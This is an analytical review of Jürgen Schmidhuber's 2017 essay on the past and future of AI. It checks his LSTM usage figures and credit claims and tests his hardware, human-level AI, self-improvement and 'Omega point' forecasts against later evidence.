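# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2017 essay "Falling Walls: The Past, Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence"

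## What does the essay say, and is its history of AI accurate?

*Falling Walls: The Past, Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a short essay by the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Scientific American published it on its blog network on 2 November 2017, with a notice that the views were not necessarily the magazine's. Schmidhuber works on neural networks, programs that learn by changing the strengths of the connections between many simple units. He is best known for Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network with a built-in memory, which he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. In 2017 he was scientific director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland.

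The occasion for the essay was the Falling Walls conference in Berlin. Each year on 9 November, the anniversary of the fall of the Berlin Wall, the organisers invite 20 scientists to present their work and ask which walls will fall next. Schmidhuber's talk was titled *Breaking the Wall Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. According to the organisers' summary, he rated the best general-purpose AI of the day as no more intelligent than an infant animal but was convinced that far superior systems were not far off. Judging by the report in Synced's *Berlin* (2017), the talk covered much the same ground as the essay: LSTM in phones and translation services, then general AI, then AI in space.

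### The course of the essay

Schmidhuber opens with his boyhood plan to build a self-improving AI that could become much smarter than he was, then retire while AIs solved the problems he could not and colonised the universe. His 1987 diploma thesis was a first step. It was about meta-learning, in which programs learn to improve their own learning algorithms, and he describes it as the first concrete research on the subject.

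Schmidhuber writes that he is still working on that plan, but that the methods his laboratories developed along the way are now available to half of humankind. He lists the five most valuable public companies of August 2017 (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon) and states that all of them rely heavily on his laboratories' networks, especially LSTM. He gives examples for each company except Microsoft.

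Schmidhuber says computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer between 1935 and 1941, which makes it about a million billion times cheaper over 75 years. If the trend continues, he expects fairly cheap LSTMs the size of the human cortex within 25 years, and perhaps cheap computers with the raw power of all human brains together a few decades later.

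He thinks more computing power would not be enough, because LSTM by itself needs a teacher who supplies the right answers. His proposal for AI that learns without a teacher is artificial curiosity, which rewards a system for improving its own predictions or skills. He expects such work to produce an AI as smart as "a little animal" within "not so many years", and thinks human-level AI may then come soon after monkey-level AI. He gives no specific year for any of these steps.

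The rest of the essay predicts that self-improving AIs will go into space, where the resources are, build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt, and transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. Schmidhuber imagines many kinds of AIs with partly conflicting goals, which he thinks is more realistic than the single all-powerful AI of science fiction. He argues that people who upload their minds to keep up would have to change beyond recognition, so humans "won't play a significant role" in spreading intelligence through the cosmos. He is comfortable with this and compares the coming step to the origin of life.

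The essay discusses commercial products at length but contains very little economics. Schmidhuber describes how companies used AI in 2017 but forecasts nothing about jobs or growth. The essay also doesn't mention "Omega", his name for a point at which he expects history to converge, or 2040, the approximate year he gives for it. Both come from his other writings. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) reuses the essay's passage on space almost word for word, places it after Omega, and changes the time AIs need to fill the reachable universe from "billions" to "tens of billions" of years.

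### How an LSTM network remembers

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the strength of a sound at different pitches, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight, or strength, of its connection, adds up the results and sends on a simple function of the total. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a procedure called backpropagation traces the error in the output backwards through the layers and calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error.

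In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds its units' outputs back into them at the next step, so it can retain information as it reads a sequence such as a sentence or a recording. Until the 1990s, recurrent networks were bad at learning links across long gaps. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, credits Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis with explaining why. During training, the error signal is multiplied repeatedly as it passes back through the steps, so it either fades away or explodes. After 100 steps, a signal multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows to almost 14,000 times its original size.

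LSTM deals with the fading by giving each memory cell a protected value and a set of gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. The cell updates its memory by this rule:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

The candidate is the new value that the cell can add to its memory. Suppose a network reading a text has to remember that a quotation has begun. At the opening quotation mark, it sets the forget gate to 0, the input gate to 1 and the candidate to 0.8, so the memory becomes 0.8. For the next 100 steps, it keeps the forget gate at 0.999 and the input gate at 0. Each step multiplies the memory by 0.999, which leaves 0.72 at the end, enough for the network to use. A unit that multiplied its memory by 0.9 at each step would have only 0.00002 left. At the closing mark, the forget gate drops to 0 and the cell can store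 something else.

During training, the error signal that travels back along this memory is multiplied by the same factors of 0.999, so the network can learn that the two marks belong together. An output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network.

The 1997 design had no forget gate, so the old memory always carried over in full, as if the gate were fixed at 1. Schmidhuber, Felix Gers and Fred Cummins added the gate in 1999–2000, and their version became standard.

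### The usage figures

The evidence is best for Google, whose engineers published their own accounts. Schmidhuber writes that LSTM "greatly improved" Google's speech recognition in 2015. In September of that year, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, announced new LSTM models for turning sound into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Google was using the models for voice search on Android and iOS and for dictation on Android. The engineers added that adopting LSTM had already improved the recogniser significantly.

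However, the September launch also introduced Connectionist Temporal Classification (CTC), a method that trains the network to output the right sounds in the right order without specifying their exact timing. Google also added a further round of training on whole sequences, put artificial noise into the training data and made the model compute less often.

A research paper by the same group, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, makes it possible to pull some of these apart, because every model in it is an LSTM. The group trained on 3 million utterances from voice search and tested on 28,000. These are the word error rates, in percent, for models that process the sound in one direction only, as a live recogniser must:

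| Training method and sound units | Before sequence training | After sequence training |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, context-dependent states | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| CTC, plain phones | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| CTC, context-dependent phones | 14.3 | 12.9 |

Errors fall by about a sixth from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and the systems at both ends use LSTM. CTC with plain phones did no better than conventional training, but it did better once the engineers used context-dependent phones, which represent a sound differently depending on its neighbours. The table includes no feedforward network, so it cannot show how much LSTM itself helped. For that, Sak and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which LSTM outperformed feedforward networks. CTC also came out of Schmidhuber's laboratory, in 2006, and Synced reported that at the conference he credited LSTM trained with CTC. That is closer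 to Google's account than the essay is, because the essay leaves out CTC.

Google's voicemail transcription is a similar case. Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, reports that errors fell by roughly half after a switch to LSTM. But the old system used a technique more than 30 years old, which predated Google's feedforward deep networks, and the team also rebuilt everything else from scratch, including the language model, which it retrained on voicemails donated by users. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from LSTM. Beaufays also dates the first launch of LSTM in Android to May 2012. This seems to conflict with the other Google post, which gives 2012 as the year of feedforward deep networks, but in both accounts LSTM was in use before the September 2015 launch.

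The source for Google Translate and the data centres is *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, by Jouppi, Young and colleagues. It describes the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google built for inference, which means running trained networks. The paper lists part of the new Google Translate among its LSTM workloads, which confirms that Translate used LSTM. It tests the chips' performance rather than the quality of the translations, so it gives no evidence of why the translations got better.

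Jouppi and colleagues also give the number behind Schmidhuber's statement that "almost 30 percent" of the computing power for inference in Google's data centres went to LSTM. In July 2016, LSTMs accounted for 29 percent of deployed TPUs. That is a share of one kind of chip, not of all inference computing, but the two shares may be close, since Jouppi and colleagues also describe their six test applications as 95 percent of the data centres' demand for neural-network inference. The essay omits the figures for other networks. Multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of feedforward network, took 61 percent, and convolutional networks, a feedforward design common in image recognition, took 5 percent. Google was using more than twice as many of these chips for feedforward networks as for LSTM. In his histories of 2019 and 2022, Schmidhuber repeats the LSTM share and adds the 5 percent for convolutional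 networks, but again omits the 61 percent for multilayer perceptrons.

The claims about Apple, Amazon and Facebook are harder to assess. Schmidhuber says LSTM was used in QuickType and Siri on almost a billion iPhones, in the spoken answers of Amazon's Alexa and in 4.5 billion Facebook translations a day. That daily total is about 52,000 translations a second, consistent with his figure of "more than 50,000". The same claims recur in his university biography, USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, and in his later histories, but these repeat his own account and don't independently confirm it. There is no particular reason to doubt that the companies used LSTM, but none of these accounts separates its contribution from that of better data or faster chips. The iPhone figure also counts devices that had the feature, not people who used it.

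### The claims to credit

Schmidhuber's boldest claim of priority is that his own 1987 thesis described the first concrete research on meta-learning. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) presents the thesis as the first in his long series of publications on the topic, which is indisputable. Whether it was the first in the whole field is debatable, because Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, already revised the rules of thumb by which it discovered new rules of thumb. Schmidhuber's claim holds only if "concrete" and "restricted only by the limits of computability" narrow it considerably.

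In 1987, the same year as his thesis, Schmidhuber also published what he believed was the first paper on genetic programming, the automatic evolution of computer programs. He has had to withdraw that claim because, by his own account, he later learned that Nichael Cramer had published on the subject in 1985. He still discusses the theme of the thesis. In Der Spiegel (2026), he says the only limits on self-improving AI are the speed of light and the available computing power, much as he did in the essay.

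Schmidhuber credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with starting deep learning in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. Their method built a network one layer at a time. It fitted each new layer to the training examples by regression, then used a separate set of examples to prune the units that did not help, and the data determined the number of layers. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers. If deep learning means training networks with many layers, 1965 is a fair starting date, although some popular histories begin in the 1980s. Today's networks instead adjust all their layers together by backpropagation, which has a separate origin.

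The essay omits the origins of backpropagation, which Schmidhuber sets out at length in his 2022 history. Seppo Linnainmaa published the method in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982, and David Rumelhart and colleagues showed in the mid-1980s that it could produce useful internal representations. The essay also leaves out the convolutional network, whose basic design Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1979 and Yann LeCun's team improved from 1989 onwards. It mentions Hochreiter as a colleague but not his 1991 analysis, which Schmidhuber elsewhere ranks among the most important documents in the history of machine learning. The essay attributes the success of LSTM to cheaper computing, while Jouppi and colleagues also credit large data sets for the revival of neural networks. A short essay has to leave things out, but these omissions tie the progress from 1965 to the phones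 of 2017 more directly to Schmidhuber's laboratories than his own longer history does.

Schmidhuber's comparison of recurrent networks to general-purpose computers, and of feedforward networks to "mere calculators", is sound as theory. A feedforward network performs a fixed number of steps, one for each layer, however hard the problem. A recurrent network can keep looping for as long as the input lasts, and in principle it can run any program that a laptop can, within the limits of its memory. But a network does not necessarily learn everything it could compute, and Schmidhuber grants that the recurrent networks of the 1980s failed to learn deep problems in practice. Companies did not always choose the more general network either, as Google's 61 percent shows. By 2021 he was noting that the Transformer, a 2017 design that compares all parts of a sequence through attention, was widely used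 for language, "a traditional LSTM domain".

Other researchers have objected for years to how Schmidhuber assigns credit. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's article on him, which cites a November 2016 New York Times article, LeCun rejected a complaint about the credit due to early pioneers and replied that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". In the quoted remark, LeCun gives no examples and does not address the authorship of LSTM. Another critic told Schmidhuber, "you are part of history not a historian". Schmidhuber quotes the line and concedes that his position seems to imply a conflict of interest, but he considers it his duty to write the history anyway because he seems to know more of it than others do.

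Much of the dispute concerns claims that the essay does not make. In his later histories, Schmidhuber traces generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images by competing with another, to his work of 1990, and a variant of the Transformer to his work of 1991. In the 2017 essay he wrote only that "other deep learning algorithms of ours" were also available to billions of users, without naming them.

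## How have its forecasts of computing power and human-level AI fared?

Schmidhuber's hardware forecasts all follow from his rule of a tenfold gain every five years, which gives approximate dates even where he names none.

### The five-year rule

A tenfold gain every five years is about 58 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Seventy-five years contain 15 five-year periods, so the total gain is 10¹⁵, the essay's "million billion". Schmidhuber credits Zuse's 1941 machine with about one operation per second, so by 2016 the same money should have bought about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

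He then applies the rule to the size of networks. By his count, the largest LSTMs of 2017 had about a billion (10⁹) connections. Five tenfold increases over 25 years would give 10¹⁴ connections in 2042. That roughly matches his figures for the human cortex, which has 15 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴ connections.

Schmidhuber estimates that all 10 billion human brains together perform at most 10³⁰ operations per second. (The copy on Scientific American's site drops the superscript and prints "1030".) Going from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ would take another 75 years, until about 2090. That is almost five decades after the cortex-sized network, somewhat longer than "a few decades later" suggests.

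But 10²⁰ operations per second is a generous ceiling for one brain. It works out to more than 600,000 operations per second for every connection in the cortex, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. At 100 operations per connection, a brain would need only about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the date would move to about 2070. Each tenfold change in the estimate shifts the date by five years.

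The last milestone is Bremermann's limit, an upper bound on how fast matter can process information. Hans Bremermann calculated it by dividing a mass's energy, mc², by Planck's constant, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. The trend would take another century to rise from 10³⁰ to this limit, reaching it in about 2190. That fits Schmidhuber's statement that it won't approach the limit "before the next century". However, the trend tracks the computing power that a given sum of money buys, while the limit is per kilogram of matter. The limit also gives no reason to think that engineers can get near it.

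### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The best recent test of the rule comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. It calculated the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and found that it grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Schmidhuber's 58 percent lies inside that range, but the test covers only three years and growth was uneven. It was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

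A longer comparison gives nearly the same result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. That again works out to 49 percent a year, whereas Schmidhuber's rule predicts about a 63-fold gain over the nine years. Epoch AI's measure gives less weight to operations on shorter, less precise numbers, which newer chips can use, so a plain count of operations would show a larger gain.

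The slower rate makes little difference to the first date and more to the later ones:

| Milestone | Tenfold steps needed | Date at Schmidhuber's rate | Date at 49 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 10¹⁴ connections | 5 from 2017 | 2042 | 2046 |
| 10³⁰ operations per second | 15 from 2016 | 2091 | 2103 |
| 10⁵⁰ operations per second | 35 from 2016 | 2191 | 2218 |

The rule concerns the computing power available for a fixed sum of money, but AI companies have increased their spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, the remaining factor of about 3.4 has to come from bigger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips. Budgets probably account for most of it, since Cottier and Rahman (2024) found in *Training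 compute costs are doubling every eight months* that costs grew 2.8-fold a year.

The AI company Anthropic is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annual rate of spending rose about 90-fold, while three years of 49 percent annual growth in computing per dollar would let each dollar buy only 3.3 times as much.

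Better algorithms are a third source of progress, which the rule doesn't cover. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and economic forces all contribute. At the upper end of that range, the price falls tenfold in one year, while Schmidhuber expected hardware to take five years to deliver the same saving.

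### Is a network with 10¹⁴ connections on schedule?

The largest model with published weights in July 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, most of which are connection strengths. Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026) reports that it overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, which may be larger.

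Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion connections, or 2.8 percent of the 10¹⁴ that Schmidhuber expects by 2042. That is well ahead of his schedule, under which networks would have about 55 billion connections in mid-2026 and reach 2.8 trillion only around 2035. But he was forecasting "rather cheap" networks, and the large models of 2026 got ahead of the trend because their developers spent more money on them.

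His extrapolation also works better for running a network than for training one. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a common approximation that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The best amount of training text grows roughly in proportion to the network's size. A network 100,000 times larger therefore needs about 100,000 times more text and 10¹⁰ times more computing to train. Under the five-year rule, the computing available at a constant price would take 50 years to grow that much, which moves the date to 2067.

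Parameters also differ from synapses, the junctions between neurons, although a Moonshot representative quoted by Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3*, compared parameters to the brain's neural connections. A parameter is a single number that normally stays the same after training, whereas the effect of a synapse depends on its recent activity and surrounding chemistry and keeps changing throughout life. A neuron's branches also process signals before they reach the cell body. On the other hand, electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, and a language model reuses the same parameters for every token.

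The number of connections is a poor guide to ability. Moonshot says K3, which has about a thirty-sixth of 10¹⁴ connections, approaches the performance of Anthropic's Fable, one of the strongest models of 2026.

### The Transformer and the return of recurrence

Schmidhuber expected the cortex-sized network to be an LSTM. The essay does not mention the Transformer, which researchers at Google had published five months earlier, in June 2017, and which soon replaced LSTM in language processing.

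The Transformer's main advantage was in training. An LSTM has to process a text in order, because each memory state depends on the previous one. A Transformer compares all the tokens of a training text with one another at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. It also keeps earlier tokens available, while an LSTM has to compress everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory.

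The disadvantage is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs up to a million comparisons, and a text of 10,000 tokens needs up to 100 million. An LSTM needs only ten times as much work for the longer text.

Several research groups are trying to recover that advantage, including one led by Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented LSTM. His group's network, xLSTM, uses memory cells whose gates no longer depend on the cell's previous output, so the chips can process a whole training text in parallel. This change removes some of the feedback that made the original LSTM so general.

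Beck and colleagues, including Hochreiter, compared xLSTM with Transformers in 672 training runs, using networks of 80 million to 7 billion parameters trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same amount of computing, xLSTM always predicted text better. It also ran faster than a Transformer of the same size, by a margin that grew with the length of the text.

These results are good, but they come from the inventors' own group, and the Transformers used a 2023 design. The test measured how well the networks predict web text, not how well they do useful work. Kimi K3 is 400 times larger than the largest network in the study. Beck and colleagues themselves call the Transformer the dominant design.

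### Artificial curiosity

Artificial curiosity is Schmidhuber's answer to LSTM's need for a teacher. One part of the system predicts what will happen next, and another chooses what to do. After each action, the predictor compares its guess with the result and learns from the error. The part that chooses actions is rewarded according to how much the predictions have improved, and it learns to seek more of that reward.

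A hypothetical robot can watch random static on a screen, flick a light switch it already understands, or push a ball across an uneven floor. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that are wrong and the reward it earns in two practice sessions.

| Activity | Error at start | Error after session 1 | Reward | Error after session 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
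| Light switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball | 40 | 28 | 12 | 22 | 6 |

The robot chooses the ball because there is nothing to learn from the static and it has already learned the switch. As it gets better, the reward shrinks, and eventually it looks for something else to learn. If the reward were the error itself, the robot would watch the static forever. In practice, small improvements are hard to tell from luck, and a system that forgets and relearns the same thing can keep collecting rewards without real progress.

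PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2011, extends the idea from predictions to skills. The system searches for a new task together with a change to its own program. It accepts the pair only if the old program fails at the new task and the changed program solves both the new task and every earlier one. It looks for the pairs that are quickest to find and check, so it tends to start with easy tasks and build on them. One obvious difficulty is that the list of old tasks to check keeps growing.

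Leading models instead start by learning to predict the next token in huge amounts of mostly human-written text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a checker scores the results, and training makes the successful steps more likely. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

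This partly supports Schmidhuber, who argued that AI needs to learn without a teacher who supplies every answer. The training also somewhat resembles curiosity, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so developers look for problems it solves some of the time. But developers still choose most of the problems and the rewards. The models also began by imitating people on a vast scale, which Schmidhuber thought a curious AI would not do.

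### From small animal to human

By the end of 2026, AI had proved famous open theorems in mathematics and could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Robots were much less advanced. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild AI has hundreds of robots working in factories, but not yet in homes. Google DeepMind is putting its Gemini model into humanoid robots and, according to *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* (Rogers), is still testing how well Gemini's intelligence works in the real world.

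In Reuters' *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of a robot software company expects humanoids to carry out most general tasks from spoken instructions as early as 2027. He thinks they will take much longer to become useful around the house. A mouse, by comparison, can find its way through an unfamiliar, cluttered house without instructions. His forecast about household use is the more telling one because company heads have good reason to be optimistic about their own products.

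Schmidhuber expected AI to reach the level of a small animal, then a monkey, then a human. He did not foresee that it would do research mathematics before it could do housework. The essay describes the "little animal" stage as one of curious and continual learning, which suggests that the sequence is about systems that learn continually from their own experience in the world. By that measure, AI has yet to reach even the first stage convincingly. If the sequence is about reasoning instead, AI skipped the animal stages and reached expert human level in some fields first.

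The likely reason is the training data. People have written down a great deal of mathematics and computer code, but there is no comparable record of how to move and handle objects. Roboticists have known since the 1980s that some tasks people find easy are hard for machines, and they call this Moravec's paradox.

Schmidhuber now emphasizes robots more. In September 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the Japanese company Sakana AI, while keeping his other positions. In Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier*, he says "The future of intelligence is not just language; it is physical AI", built on models that predict how the world will respond to actions. Hochreiter is working on the same problem at his company NXAI. In Judex's *KI-Forscher Hochreiter* (2026), he says the company is building "the brain for robots".

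Schmidhuber remains vague about timing. In an interview with The Nomad Magazine, he says he has predicted since the 1970s that something like artificial general intelligence could arrive within his lifetime, when many colleagues expected it to take far longer. Many of them have since moved towards his view. His forecast is still hard to test because it covers a lifetime.

### AI that speeds up AI research

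In the essay, AI self-improvement takes off after human-level AI, but a partial form of it has come earlier. The evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a figure of 1.9 times from an internal version of Epoch AI's index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster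 growth in computing doesn't explain it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

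Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing each contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing's contribution stays at one unit, algorithms must improve three times as fast to raise the total from two units to four. Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace with the same computing takes nine times the labour.

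With other assumptions, she gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is weak evidence. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. With equal contributions and an overall speed-up of 1.4, the labour needed is only about three times the old amount.

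Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether the process can sustain itself through a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. He thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would block any speed-up from extra labour. But the shortage could still matter later, and he considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

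METR also measured something different from the self-improvement Schmidhuber had in mind. In Schmidhuber (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, he reserves the term for a system that can rewrite its own learning algorithm in any computable way and keeps only the useful changes. At Anthropic, people still direct the research, and AI helps them do it faster. Schmidhuber writes that self-improving software has become practical, but that full self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

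## Where does the date 2040 come from, and does the pattern behind it hold?

In other writings than the 2017 essay, Schmidhuber expects history to reach an "Omega point" in "2040 or so", when the gaps between great historical events shrink to nothing.

The name Omega comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who used it for the final stage of human evolution. The more common word is "singularity", which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used in 1958 when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised it in the 1990s, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date at 2045. Schmidhuber prefers Omega, partly because it "sounds a bit like 'Oh my God'". Since 2003 he has supported the 2040 date with three different lists of events.

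### Breakthroughs in computing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, picked out the "greatest moments in computing history". Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623. About two centuries later, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer. After another century, Kurt Gödel founded theoretical computer science (1931) and Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer (1941). Half a century after that came the World Wide Web (1990). Each gap is about half the previous one, so the next breakthrough was due 25 years after the Web, in 2015. Adding up all the remaining gaps gives the date of Omega:

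1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 1990 + 50 = 2040

The sum depends on the length of the last completed gap, which Schmidhuber rounds to 50 years. The gap is 49 years if counted from Zuse's machine, which puts Omega in 2039, and 59 years if counted from Gödel's paper, which puts Omega in 2049. The halving also depends on leaving out the transistor and the microchip, which he describes as "rather predictable, incremental progress". If the list included the transistor of 1947, the last gaps would be roughly 100, 6 and 43 years.

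Schmidhuber expected the fastest computers to match the brain's raw computing power by 2015. He was confident that the upheaval of that year, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and a program search like his Gödel machine's. Universal learners can in principle learn any pattern that a computer program can produce. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the change will help it reach its goal.

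The timing was fairly good. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, enough for one brain at 100 operations per connection but far below Schmidhuber's upper limit of 10²⁰. Deep neural networks won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012, and one beat a Go champion in 2016. But no single event of 2015 compares with the arrival of the Web, and most people noticed the change only when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

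Schmidhuber was wrong about the method. Deep learning involves no proofs about the changes it makes, so it is one of the heuristic methods he thought the new AI was abandoning. In his 2022 history, he writes that mathematically optimal AIs are "not yet practically feasible" and that practical AI relies on "suboptimal" techniques such as neural networks. In 2003, he would have done better to bet on his own LSTM, which was then six years old.

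By 2006 Schmidhuber had also tied Omega to hardware. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he assumed that computers became 1,000 times faster every decade, so single machines would approach the power of all human brains together between 2030 and 2040. The rate in the 2017 essay is only 100-fold a decade, which delays that milestone until about 2090. He kept the date of Omega even though this argument no longer supported it.

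### Human history in lifetimes

The 2006 paper also extends the pattern to more than 40,000 years of human history. The unit is a lifetime of 80 years, and each step back doubles the distance from 2040. Modern humans start to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before Omega. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64 and the ancient Greeks at 32. Personal computers and the Web come at half a lifetime. Schmidhuber allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent".

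Some of the entries are off by much more. He puts the bow and arrow about 20,500 years before Omega, but archaeologists have since found probable arrowheads in South Africa that are about 60,000 years old. The entry for eight lifetimes, which corresponds to the year 1400, includes both the Mongol Empire and the Reformation. A 10 percent error allows dates from 1336 to 1464, but the Mongol Empire was at its largest in about 1279 and the Reformation began in 1517.

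This version also moves the next step from 2015 to 2020. In a companion paper, *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), he wrote that many computers would by then have substantially more raw power than a brain. For the following step, around 2031, he asked whether practical Gödel machines would start runaway self-improvement. The closest system to a practical Gödel machine so far is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which rewrites its own code, testing its changes instead of proving that they help.

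### All of time in quarters

In 2014 Schmidhuber extended the pattern back to the Big Bang. He repeatedly divided the age of the universe by 4 and found an important event near each result. The table gives the exact result of each division, the event he matched to it, and the date that most specialists now accept for that event.

| Time before 2040 | Schmidhuber's event | Currently accepted date |
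|---|---|---|
| 13.8 billion years | Big Bang | 13.8 billion years ago |
| 3.45 billion | Life | At least 3.5 billion years ago, with disputed traces up to 4.1 billion |
| 863 million | Animal-like, mobile life | Clear animal fossils from about 575 million years ago; genetic estimates of 700–800 million |
| 216 million | Mammals | About 205–225 million years ago |
| 54 million | First primates | Clear fossils from 56 million years ago, possible ones from 66 million |
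| 13.5 million | First hominids | Great apes about 15–20 million years ago; the separate human line about 6–7 million |
| 3.37 million | First stone tools | 3.3 million years ago (disputed) or 2.6–3 million |
| 842,000 | Controlled fire | About 800,000 to 1 million years ago; regular use much later |
| 211,000 | Anatomically modern humans | About 300,000 years ago |
| 52,600 | Behaviourally modern humans spread | Main spread from Africa 50,000–70,000 years ago; symbolic objects are older |
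| 13,200 | Agriculture and first settlements | Farming about 11,500 years ago; some settlements earlier |
| 3,290 (1250 BC) | Iron Age and first population explosion | Iron Age from about 1200 BC |
| 823 (1217) | Guns and rockets in China | Guns in the 13th century |
| 206 (1834) | Industrial revolution | About 1760–1840 |
| 51 (1989) | End of the Cold War, World Wide Web | 1989–1991 |
| 13 (2027) | Cheap AI with the power of a human brain | Still open |

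Some of the matches are good, particularly those for mammals, the Iron Age and the end of the Cold War, but others are poor. The oldest clear animal fossils are a third younger than the pattern predicts, and *Homo sapiens* is about 40 percent older. Several entries have more than one defensible date, so Schmidhuber can take whichever best fits the pattern. "Hominid", for example, can mean all great apes or, in older usage, only the human line.

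The lists of 2006 and 2014 also disagree with each other. Agriculture comes 10,240 years before Omega in the first and about 13,200 in the second. With a 10 percent error on each, the two ranges don't overlap. The accepted date of about 11,500 years ago lies between them, 12 or 13 percent away from each. Guns move from a step at 640 years to one at 823. The later list omits printing and also writing, which Schmidhuber in 2006 called the most important invention of recorded history, because none of its steps falls near either.

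Schmidhuber reports that he also tried thirds, fifths and "harmonic proportions", but that "only quarters seem to work". He presents this as a curious fact about history. It also means he chose the ratio after seeing which one fitted, so the fit is much weaker evidence for the pattern.

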